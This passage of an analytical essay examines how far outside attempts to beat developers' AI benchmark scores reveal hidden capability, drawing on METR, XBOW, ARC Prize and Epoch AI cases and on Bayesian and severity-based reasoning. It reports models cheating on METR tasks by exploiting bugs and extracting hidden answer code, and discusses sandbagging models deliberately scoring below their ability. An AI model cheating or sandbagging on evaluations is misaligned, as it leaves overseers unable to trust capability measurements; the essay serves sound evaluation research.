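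The lab didn't recalculate METR's 1.81 on the repaired tasks. Some of METR's speedup may come from faults that its filters missed, and METR thought some flawed tasks probably remained. Such faults seem unlikely to explain all of the speedup, since, depending on the model, METR's agents sped up 69% to 95% of the problems by more than 2%. The claim that the original score was well below the ceiling at METR's budget is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 1.81.

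A speedup is also easier to inflate than a pass rate. METR took the fastest correct solution from hundreds of attempts, so one false result can determine the score for a task. Each additional attempt is another chance for a bug to produce the winner. Somebody therefore has to check the winning solutions, not just a sample of all solutions.

### When the model cheats

METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is its standard rule, to more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. Whether a challenger could fairly claim the higher figure depends on what counts as cheating.

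METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A cheating run isn't a valid success, so the figure of 270 hours doesn't set a lower bound on what the model can achieve without cheating. It might reflect the model's skill at finding loopholes, which would matter in a separate security test.

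Counting every cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may have been able to and taken the shortcut because it was there. Leaving these runs out would avoid that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval for the standard method, 5 to 40 hours, was also wide. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or longer.

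A 30-hour result from GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard rule would still fall inside the interval around 11.3 hours, so a challenger who got one would need a task-by-task comparison to claim success on the third premise.

A challenger could still raise the score legitimately. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. If a rewritten prompt led the model to stop looking for loopholes and solve more tasks honestly, those successes would be valid and would show that METR's 11.3 hours was too low. Fixing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would also help, provided both the old and new set-ups were run on the fixed tasks.

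### Recent claims about hacking

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that third parties have "reportedly" used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities than pre-deployment tests had measured. They cite two works. The first is *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, in which Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) set out to improve on Google DeepMind's results and ended up saturating InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking tasks. The second is about GPT-5 and comes from XBOW, a company that offers automated penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do).

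OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 performed about as well as its earlier model o3 on hacking challenges, and that it couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. About a week later, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that when XBOW put GPT-5 into its own product, the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. In a run on real targets, the agent broke into nearly twice as many as before in the same time.

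"As before" refers to XBOW's previous agent, which combined Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. XBOW kept its scaffold and changed the model, so its figures show that GPT-5 did better than those models inside XBOW's product. To show that OpenAI's score was too low, XBOW would have had to keep GPT-5 and OpenAI's tests and change the scaffold. It didn't run OpenAI's tests, and it didn't report how GPT-5 did on the internal benchmark with a plain scaffold, which would at least have shown how much of the 79% came from the platform.

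XBOW's results and OpenAI's could easily both be right. De Moor and Ziegler write that they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment. They quote the GPT-5 system card, in which OpenAI called its results likely "lower bounds on model capability" because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. XBOW's work doesn't satisfy the second premise if it is taken as a challenge to OpenAI's score.

OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5 was no great advance in hacking, but XBOW, a company whose business is hacking, found it much more useful than anything it had used before. De Moor and Ziegler add that XBOW had got little out of o3, though they give no figures. XBOW's experience still gave readers in August 2025 a reason to doubt that OpenAI's tests captured what GPT-5 could do with good tools.

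XBOW's commercial interest is a reason to discount the claim somewhat, since the company sells the kind of specialised platform that it says is needed to bring out "hidden hacking power". XBOW also chose the tests, ran them and decided which results to publish. De Moor and Ziegler do report one unflattering detail, that the company's automatic checker wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's attacks for one type of flaw. Some of the reported successes might therefore have been false, at least before XBOW corrected them. XBOW still evaluates models inside its own workflows and not in isolation, according to its post about GPT-5.5 (XBOW, 2026).

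### What a success leaves open

A valid success sets a minimum for the elicitation gap. If the outsiders in the invented case reached 46%, the developer's 30% was at least about 16 points too low. The gap could be much larger, since the outsiders may also have stopped early. Glazunov and Brand hadn't searched extensively for the best settings, and their scores on the original memory corruption tests were still rising with more tries and more steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with twenty tries, 0.68 with forty, and 0.76 with twenty tries when each try could take 32 steps instead of 16.

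METR's speedups on KernelBench were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts. METR also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions, and the fine-tuned model almost caught up with the stronger o3-mini on a small set of new tasks. So even METR's much better result probably underestimated what the models could do. When a challenger gets full marks, as Naptime did on the buffer overflow tests, evaluators need a harder test to detect any further capability.

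Beating a score also doesn't mean that the model is dangerous. If the developer in the invented case treats 60% as the danger threshold, a new score of 46% is still below it, but the margin has shrunk from 30 points to 14. Whether that margin is enough depends on how much further another team might raise the score. Despite the perfect score, Glazunov and Brand thought that language models still needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. The test programs were short, each was certain to contain a flaw, and the model knew where to send its input, whereas much of the work in real software is finding the right place to look.

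That judgement was about the models of 2024. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in AISI's tests GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. An elicitation gap that was harmless in 2024 could matter a good deal with a model that capable.

The lower score sometimes reflects carelessness by whoever reported it. Letting a model reason before it answers was already a well-known technique in 2024, and Glazunov and Brand cite work on it from 2021 and 2022. Bhatt and colleagues could easily have tried it. But they were comparing many models, and giving them all the same simple prompt was reasonable for that purpose. Their mistake was to draw a conclusion about real attacks from a test that left out most of what an attacker would do.

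In other cases the charge of carelessness would be unfair. KernelBench spent about a dollar per problem on a new benchmark and couldn't be expected to put four weeks into optimising somebody else's models. OpenAI published its GPT-5 results with an explicit warning that better scaffolding might raise them. By the standard of METR's 2024 guidelines, a higher score alone isn't enough to call a developer careless. Critics would also have to show that the winning method was both known and affordable when the developer ran its tests.

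## How far one failure should shift belief

The outsiders in the invented hacking case scored 28%, short of the developer's 30%. One success would have proved that some permitted method beats 30%. The developer would like to claim that no permitted method does, but the outsiders tried perhaps a dozen of the methods in M, and any of the others could beat 30%.

A failed search can prove that no permitted method beats the developer's score if it tries every one. If the rules allowed only five prompts, a team could do this by running each prompt enough times to rule out luck. But realistic rules permit more prompts, scaffolds and training runs than anyone could list or try.

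AI agents also draw conclusions from their own failed searches. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studied agents that try to exploit software weaknesses in long runs, occasionally restarting from a summary of their progress. In some summaries, the agents declared a capability impossible. Agents using a DeepSeek model later achieved the capability in 43 of these cases (10.6%), compared with 21.8% of cases where no summary had declared it impossible. For a MiMo model, the figures were 18 cases (13.7%) and 28.7%. The agents' judgements were therefore informative but sometimes wrong.

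The comparison probably makes the judgements look better than they were. It counted successes at any point in the other runs, even before the first summary. Agents also stopped sooner, on average, after restarting from a summary with such a judgement, so the judgement may have caused some of the failures.

### The update after a failure

How much a failure shows depends mainly on the challenger's power, which is the probability that the challenger would beat the reported score if there were a gap. Suppose there are 1,000 cases like the invented one, half of them have a gap, and each challenger has a power of 0.8. In the 500 cases with a gap, 400 challengers succeed and 100 fail. In the 500 cases without a gap, all 500 challengers fail. Only 100 of the 600 failures are in cases with a gap, so a failure lowers the probability of a gap from 50% to about 17%.

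The general formula follows in the same way. Let g be the prior probability of a gap, meaning the probability that a reader gives it before the attempt, and let p be the power. Then

P(gap, given a failure) = g(1 − p) / (g(1 − p) + 1 − g).

The numerator is the probability that there is a gap and the challenger misses it. The denominator adds the probability that there is no gap, treating failure as certain in that case. A lucky run could still produce a false success, but if that happened 5% of the time, the 17% in the example would hardly change.

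| Power | Prior of 0.2 | Prior of 0.5 | Prior of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A reader who starts with a 0.5 probability that a gap exists should barely move after a weak challenger fails, but should be fairly confident that there is no gap after a challenger with a power of 0.95 fails. Raising a challenger's power from 0.8 to 0.95 matters more than it may seem, because it cuts the chance of missing a gap from 20% to 5%. The same 15-point increase matters much less for a weak challenger, since going from 0.2 to 0.35 only lowers the reader's probability of a gap after a failure from 0.44 to 0.39.

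### Large gaps and small ones

A challenger's chance of detecting a gap depends on the gap's size. In a 50-task test, a 10-point gap is five tasks, and chance alone often moves a score by three tasks. A 40-point gap is 20 tasks. Two weeks of work could easily miss the 10-point gap but would probably reveal at least part of the 40-point gap.

Suppose a reader considers three possibilities: no gap, a gap of 10 points and a gap of 40 points. The third column below shows each prior multiplied by the probability that the challenger would fail in that case. The last column shows each of those products divided by their total, 0.67.

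| Possibility | Prior and power | Prior × chance of failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0.4, certain to fail | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10-point gap | 0.3, power 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 40-point gap | 0.3, power 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The failure counts mainly against the large gap. The small gap is now slightly more probable than before the attempt, because it has gained some of the probability that the large gap lost.

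If the developer treats 60% as dangerous, it could reasonably say that the failed attempt made a dangerous gap much less likely. A 40-point gap would put the ceiling at 70%, and its probability has dropped from 0.30 to 0.04. A 10-point gap would put the ceiling at 40%, well below the threshold. The developer would have weaker grounds for saying that 30% was about the best anyone could do, since the probability of that is still only 0.60.

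All of this depends on the outsiders' power against the 40-point gap being 0.9. If it were 0.3, and their power against the small gap were 0.1, the probability of the large gap would fall only from 0.30 to 0.24.

If each try with a single set-up succeeds with probability r, the power of 128 tries, meaning the chance of at least one success, is exactly 1 − (1 − r)^128. That is 12% when r is 0.1%, 72% when r is 1%, and 99.9% when r is 5%. This is why the 128 straight failures in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* did not rule out a success rate of about 2.3%. The formula accounts only for luck, but a challenger's power also depends on whether it tries the right method.

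Power usually rises with the size of the gap, because there tend to be several ways to get part of a large improvement. But a large gap can depend on one detail, such as the sentence whose absence from Glazunov and Brand's prompt held back Gemini 1.5 Flash. A sandbagging model could also score 40 points below its capability on every ordinary prompt. The power of 0.9 might be right for gaps caused by a clumsy scaffold, but far too high for gaps caused by a single missing detail or by sandbagging.

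### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo judges evidence by asking whether the test would have exposed an error. *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018), the opening part of her book on statistical inference, sets out a weak and a strong version of her severity requirement. Under the weak version, people have no evidence for a claim if they have done nothing to rule out the ways it could be false. The strong version adds that a claim gains support if it passes a test that was highly capable of finding its flaws.

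Mayo uses her own weight as an example. Before a trip, she weighed herself on three scales, and all three registered three more pounds when she held three copies of her one-pound book. After the trip, all three showed a gain of four or five pounds, so she had to accept that she had put on weight. The test with the books would have been just as useful if she had seen no gain, because she already knew the scales could detect one. The equivalent check for a challenger is whether it can find a capability already known to be in the model.

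In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) apply the requirement to negative results. In one of their examples, a researcher takes 100 measurements to test whether the true average of some quantity is above 12, and will report an excess only if the measured average is above 12.4. The measured average is 12.3. An optimist called Ms Rosy concludes that the true average is no higher than 12.1. But if it were 12.1, the measured average would have been above 12.3 only 16% of the time, so the test was unlikely to expose an error in her claim. The same result is excellent evidence that the true average is no higher than 13, because if it were 13, the measured average would almost certainly have been above 12.3.

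Mayo and Spanos trace the idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who wrote in 1955 that failing to detect an effect confirms nothing if the chance of detecting it was "extremely slim". He added that the situation would be radically different if that chance, called the test's power, were above 0.95.

In the hacking case, if a challenger reports only whether it beat the score, the claim that there is no 40-point gap has passed a test with a severity of 0.9, which equals the power against that gap. The claim that there is no 10-point gap has passed with a severity of only 0.2, so Mayo would regard it as poorly tested.

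Severity and power aren't the same in general, because severity depends on the actual result, while power depends only on the cut-off for success. In the Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of an earlier book by Mayo, the reviewer admits to having once confused the two. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* disputes the common reading of severity as power with a different cut-off. In Ms Rosy's test, a lower measurement would be better evidence that the true average is low. The same doesn't hold for challengers' scores, because a team that scores 10% may simply have a broken scaffold.

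### Sober on absence of evidence

Elliott Sober, also a philosopher of science, relies on the law of likelihood, according to which a result favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. An attempt with power p had a probability of failing of 1 − p if there was a gap and 1 if there wasn't, so the ratio for a failure is 1 − p. A failure therefore favours "no gap" by 20 to 1 when the power is 0.95, but by only 1.25 to 1 when it is 0.2.

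Sober used this reasoning against the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, explains the argument with an expedition that looks for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Finding one is more probable if the species share an ancestor than if they don't. Failing to find one is therefore less probable if they share an ancestor, because the probabilities of finding and not finding one add up to 1. So if finding a fossil would support the idea of a common ancestor, failing to find one must count against it, if only slightly.

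If a challenger had any chance of finding a gap between the developer's score and what the model can do, a failed attempt is evidence against that gap. The economics site Econlib quotes a short proof by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the prior is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result. If the prior probability of a gap is 0.5 and the challenger has a 0.8 chance of finding a gap that exists, the challenger succeeds 40% of the time, which raises the probability of a gap to 1. It fails the other 60% of the time, and a failure must lower the probability to about 0.17 for the average to equal 0.5.

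Strevens reports that Sober charitably interprets the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to mean that absence of evidence is usually only very weak evidence of absence. That is fair for weak challengers but wrong for strong ones. Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025) likewise argues that if a test had high power to detect an effect large enough to matter, its failure to find one is evidence that there isn't one.

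The slogan does hold when the power is zero. Strevens sets aside expeditions that never dug because, for example, the truck broke down on the way. Outsiders whose access to the model failed on the first day are in the same position, and the developer shouldn't count them as having tried.

### Where Mayo and Sober disagree

For a simple failure, Mayo's severity is p and Sober's ratio is 1 − p, so you can work out either from the other. The two approaches differ on what a low p means. If p is 0.01, then under the law of likelihood the failure still favours "no gap", by about 1.01 to 1, whereas Mayo would say that nobody has really tested the claim. A developer could mislead people by reporting that the failure favours "no gap" without giving the ratio.

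In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), from the same book, Mayo quotes an example by the philosopher Ian Hacking. An army captures an enemy tank with the serial number 2176 and knows that the numbers start at 1. Of all the possible totals, the law of likelihood gives the most support to exactly 2,176 tanks, although few people would believe that the army had happened to capture the highest-numbered one. Likewise, after a failed attempt, the law always gives the most support to "no gap", because that is the hypothesis that makes failure certain.

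It shares this advantage with any hypothesis constructed to fit the failure. A critic could suggest afterwards that there is a 40-point gap which only an untried trick would reveal. That hypothesis also makes the outsiders' failure certain, so the failure can't count against it. The statistician Richard Royall, a leading defender of the law of likelihood, accepts that if someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck, the law favours "all 52 cards are aces of diamonds" over "this is a normal deck" by a factor of 52. He says a reader who finds this hard to believe should have given the trick deck a low prior, while Mayo says the draw never tested the trick-deck hypothesis. On either view, the critic needs some other reason to suspect a hidden trick, such as signs that the model is sandbagging.

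They also disagree about the rules for stopping. Suppose the outsiders have found a better set-up, but because scores vary, it beats 30% in only three runs out of four. A single run would fail to show the improvement 25% of the time. If the attempt can include up to five runs, but the developer may end it after any run that falls short, it ends in a reported failure 76% of the time.

Suppose the first run falls short and the developer stops there. Under the law of likelihood, the probability of this record if the better set-up exists is 0.25, with or without the stopping rule. Mayo objects that this ignores how easily the procedure could have produced the same conclusion in error. Followers of Sober have a good reply if they can see every run, since any earlier run that beat 30% would be in the record. If the developer says only that the attempt failed, Sober's followers need the rule too,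 and their probability also becomes 0.76. A developer who wants outsiders to trust a failure should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and publish all of them.

### Readers with different priors

A critic may begin with an 80% probability of a gap and the developer with 20%. If a challenger with a power of 0.8 then fails, the critic ends at 44% and the developer at 5%. The critic could fairly object that both starting probabilities were arbitrary, so the results are too.

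The critic and the developer can still agree on what the attempt contributed. Multiplying the prior odds of a gap by 1 − p gives the odds after a failure. The critic's odds fall from 4:1 to 0.8:1, and the developer's from 0.25:1 to 0.05:1. Both fall to a fifth of their earlier value, so a challenger can publish the ratio of 0.2 and let readers apply it to their own priors. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* quotes Royall's distinction between how to interpret an observation as evidence, what to believe and what to do, and the ratio addresses only the first of these.

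The ratio is independent of a reader's prior only if the challenger reports it separately for each size of gap. Two readers might both start with a 60% chance of some gap and accept that the attempt had a power of 0.2 for a 10-point gap and 0.9 for a 40-point one. The first reader splits the 60% equally between the two sizes, as in the earlier table, and ends with a 40% chance of some gap. The second gives 50% to the 10-point gap and 10% to the 40-point one, and ends at 51%. A single ratio for "any gap" would hide this difference, so the challenger should report a ratio of 0.8 for the 10-point gap and 0.1 for the 40-point one.

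Separating the prior from the test also shows where a reader's confidence comes from. If the developer's own work was so thorough that a reader puts the chance of a gap at 5%, a failure by a challenger with a power of 0.2 lowers it only to 4%. The reader is right to be confident, but almost all of that confidence comes from the developer's work. A reader who starts at 90% should still see a 31% chance of a gap after a challenger with a power of 0.95 has failed. Mayo would say that the developer's claim had passed a severe test, but she uses severity to measure how well people have probed a claim, not how probable it is.

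### When nobody knows the power

The more serious difficulty is that challengers rarely know their own power. If that power, p, is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, a reader whose belief started at 0.5 could end anywhere from 0.47 to 0.09.

Strevens makes this point with an expedition looking for fossils of a creature that may never have existed. Everyone would agree that finding one shows the creature existed, however likely the find was. They would also agree that finding none counts somewhat against its existence, but not on how much, because that depends on where such animals lived, how often they fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists could conclude that the creature probably never existed or "that we have not looked nearly hard enough". Strevens therefore suggests another reading of the slogan, on which absence of evidence is usually some evidence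 of absence but not objective evidence.

A challenger's power depends on its chances of thinking of a method that works, carrying it out properly within the budget, and recognising and confirming the improvement. With made-up probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for these steps, the power is only 0.27. A team might feel fairly confident about each step and still overestimate its chance of completing all of them.

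*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper limits on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of it. It also argues that failing to elicit a capability isn't, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That is correct when there is no estimate of the challenger's power, but a failure by a challenger with a known power of 0.95 would be strong evidence. Experiments would have to show whether anyone can measure power that well.

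The paper also separates misuse from the risk of a misaligned model acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people can get a model to do, so a failure by capable people is relevant. A misaligned model might use capabilities that human testers never found. Even an attempt with a power of 0.95 against the gaps that human attackers could exploit may therefore be weak evidence about what such a model could do.

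## Challengers who fall short, match the score or test a different system

Challengers rarely know how likely they were to find a better method if one existed, but their score gives some idea. Suppose the outsiders in the invented hacking case had scored 10% instead of 28%. If the developer's 30% is valid, a better method exists than any the outsiders found. A team that couldn't match a method known to work would probably have missed an even better one, so its failure is mostly evidence about the team.

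If the outsiders had written their own prompts and scaffold and reached 30%, they would clearly be competent, and two different methods would have reached about the same score. That would be better evidence that the model itself is the limit, though something else, such as a shared token budget, may have limited both teams.

Or the outsiders might have tested a revised set of tasks, or a version of the model that the developer released two months later. Their score wouldn't test the developer's claim, which was about the original model and tasks. A headline could fairly describe any of these teams as having failed to beat the developer's score.

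### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. In September 2026, the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gave two scores for the new model on the same tasks: 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

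The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compact the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI claimed the 99.9% score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. If ARC Prize had run only the Standard harness, readers would have seen an independent score of 62.7%, 37 points below OpenAI's. That would have shown that Astra doesn't reach 99.9% with a minimal set-up, but not that OpenAI's claim was false. It would also have been very poor evidence that 62.7% was close to the best Astra could do.

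With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with the reasoning effort set to "none". In the Standard results, the score rose from 17.5% to 38.6%, 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% as ARC Prize raised the reasoning effort from low to maximum. The last two steps added only 4.5 and 3.4 points, so a reader of those results alone might have guessed that the limit was in the sixties. Higher spending doesn't explain the difference, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

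ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, not to try to beat OpenAI's score. It writes in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". Whether 62.7% falls short therefore depends on the claim. If OpenAI claims that Astra can reach 99.9% with features available to any customer, a run without those features is a weak attempt to match it. If the claim is about the Standard rules, the relevant score is 62.7%, not 99.9%.

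OpenAI had raised the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

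OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. He still ruled out harnesses built specially for the benchmark.

A shortfall can also come from how the model was run. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, describes several such causes in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some companies that host open models returned empty or cut-off answers, which lower a score if the tester marks them wrong.

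A weak set-up lowered Epoch's own earlier scores. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for the bug-fixing test, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that this significantly improved performance. Any shortfall between the earlier scores and the developers' would therefore partly have reflected Epoch's old set-up.

A large shortfall may instead mean that the developer's score is flawed, perhaps because of leaked answers or lenient marking. That is worth investigating, but it would tell us little about the most the model can do. If the developer's 30% were invalid and the outsiders' 10% became the best valid score, there would still be no good reason to think the model couldn't score higher.

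### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

METR usually measures time horizons with one of two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe, and has tested whether a different scaffold produces a better score. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one subagent gives strategic advice before each action, several others suggest actions, and another group compares the suggestions. Only the highest-rated action goes ahead.

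Many people expected Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, to do much better than either, because the companies have optimised them for their own models. A LessWrong post from April 2026, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, called METR's software "almost certainly worse" and complained that METR had never tested the two products. A correction was added after a reader said that METR had tested them, and one author found the result "really surprising".

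METR had published that result in a note dated 13 February 2026. It had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and for GPT-5 with Triframe. A METR researcher then remeasured Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, and used bootstrapping to compare each pair.

Bootstrapping estimates how much a result depends on chance, including which tasks happened to be in the test. A computer draws a random sample from the actual results, with some drawn more than once and others not at all. It calculates both time horizons from that sample, records which is longer, and repeats the process many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but METR didn't find either difference statistically significant.

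These percentages don't show how large the difference is. A share of 50.7% could come from a precise comparison of two scaffolds that perform almost equally well, or from a comparison so noisy that it would have missed a large advantage. Telling these apart requires the range of differences across the samples. If Claude Code's time horizon had been between 0.7 and 1.4 times ReAct's in 95% of the samples, for example, METR could have ruled out a doubling but not a 20% gain. METR appropriately claims only that, for these two models, the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference".

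METR's time horizon estimates have wide margins of error, but a comparison of two scaffolds on the same tasks can be more precise than either estimate. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and if the tasks happen to be unusually hard, both scaffolds score lower. A METR employee made a similar point about comparing models in a reply to the LessWrong post.

### How METR checked its own failure

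A new scaffold can score worse than the default because somebody installed it badly. To check for this, the researcher read the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than the default scaffold. In some of them, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored the runs.

The note mentions no similar search for ReAct or Triframe runs that were wrongly marked as failures. This one-sided checking, usually a fault, makes the failure more convincing here because Claude Code and Codex still didn't win even with the benefit of the corrections.

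The researcher also ran an automatic cheating scanner over all the runs and read those it flagged. Without this step, invalid successes could have put or kept a scaffold in the lead.

Claude Code might also have tied with ReAct because it needed more tokens. Each model initially had the same budget whichever scaffold it used, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Scores for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code showed no clear plateau as token use increased, so the researcher ran that combination again with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, which makes a shortage of tokens an unlikely explanation for the tie. METR reports no such rerun for Codex.

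These checks make it less likely that a real advantage went unnoticed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that only a bug or a tight budget could have hidden a doubled time horizon from METR. If the checks cut the chance of that from 40% to 10%, METR's chance of detecting a doubling rises from 60% to 90%. The failure to find one then favours "no doubling" by 10 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1.

METR acknowledges that its versions of Claude Code and Codex were "still rough around the edges" and that a prompt encouraging the models not to give up early might have helped moderately. The researcher also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may be much better at using Codex, but doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon.

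The transcripts contain other behaviour that better prompts might fix. GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply, probably because people mostly use Codex interactively. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On another task it repeatedly used up most of its limited queries with a script that didn't print the answers. METR's result therefore applies to the two products more or less as shipped, and an expert who spent a month adapting them might do better.

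METR also isn't a fully independent challenger here. It chose the tasks, produced the scores to beat, installed the rival scaffolds and decided when they were working well enough. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had designed those scaffolds, but METR was responsible for getting them to perform well. This can matter even if nobody at METR is biased, because people tend to be better at running software they use every day.

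The default scaffolds also had a small advantage. Preliminary measurements suggested that, of METR's two scaffolds, ReAct worked better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Claude Code and Codex therefore had to beat whichever scaffold appeared better for each model, and part of its lead over the other may have been luck.

METR also found no major improvement in earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Those results make a lucky tie less likely, but they also came from METR. If Anthropic's Claude Code team tried to beat METR's score and only matched it, that would be stronger evidence.

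### Equal totals, different tasks

Two teams can get the same total and still show that both scores are too low. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest section. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch ran the model first in OpenAI's web app, where it could search the web and run code, and later in Epoch's own scaffold. The model solved six problems, or 13%, each time.

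Each run solved six problems, including two that the other missed, so together they solved eight, or 17%. A second run of either set-up might have added a problem or two by luck, so this doesn't prove that the set-ups had different strengths. But GPT-5 Pro could clearly solve more than 13% of the problems in two tries.

In the invented case, suppose the developer solved 15 of the 50 tasks and the outsiders solved 14, with only six in common. Together they solved 23 tasks, or 46%. An attacker could run both methods and keep whichever attack worked. If the budget covers running both, the outsiders' failed attempt has shown that the limit is well above 30%. If instead all 14 of the outsiders' tasks are among the developer's 15, the result fits much better with a limit near 30%.

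### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of over 25% for o3, which it hadn't yet released. On 18 April 2025, after the release, Epoch published its own score of about 10%. The two organisations had tested different systems, but *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the model had done worse than OpenAI originally stated.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that the public o3, which was tuned for chat and other products, was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December 2024. On ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle test, the December preview had scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. The public model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. Some of that drop may be specific to the puzzles, because OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's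 training.

The computing power also differed. *Nobody's Perfect* quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying that the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computation on each problem. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the public o3 offers less computing power than the preview did. Elliot Glazer, who created FrontierMath, wrote that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. He was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher level of performance.

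The third difference was the set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. This probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means o3 solved about 29. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, and o3 also solved the ten public problems that Epoch left out, its score would be only 39 out of 180, or 22%. Epoch lists a more powerful scaffold at OpenAI as another possible cause.

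Epoch's 10% therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's 25% or confirm that it was valid, and it wasn't a failed attempt to beat that score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and had the solutions to all but 50. That access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it is a reason to want someone else to reproduce the score. Doing so would have required the December model and OpenAI's settings.

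Epoch's number was more useful to a customer deciding whether to pay for o3 in April 2025, because it described a model the customer could buy, while the December claim mattered more to anyone worried about what OpenAI could do with its own models. Both numbers are now out of date, because an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

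### Questions to ask about a failure

The first question is whether the challenger could reproduce the reported score using the developer's own set-up. Glazunov and Brand did so before they tried Naptime. This check matters just as much when the new method fails, because a successful reproduction makes a faulty installation of the test an unlikely explanation.

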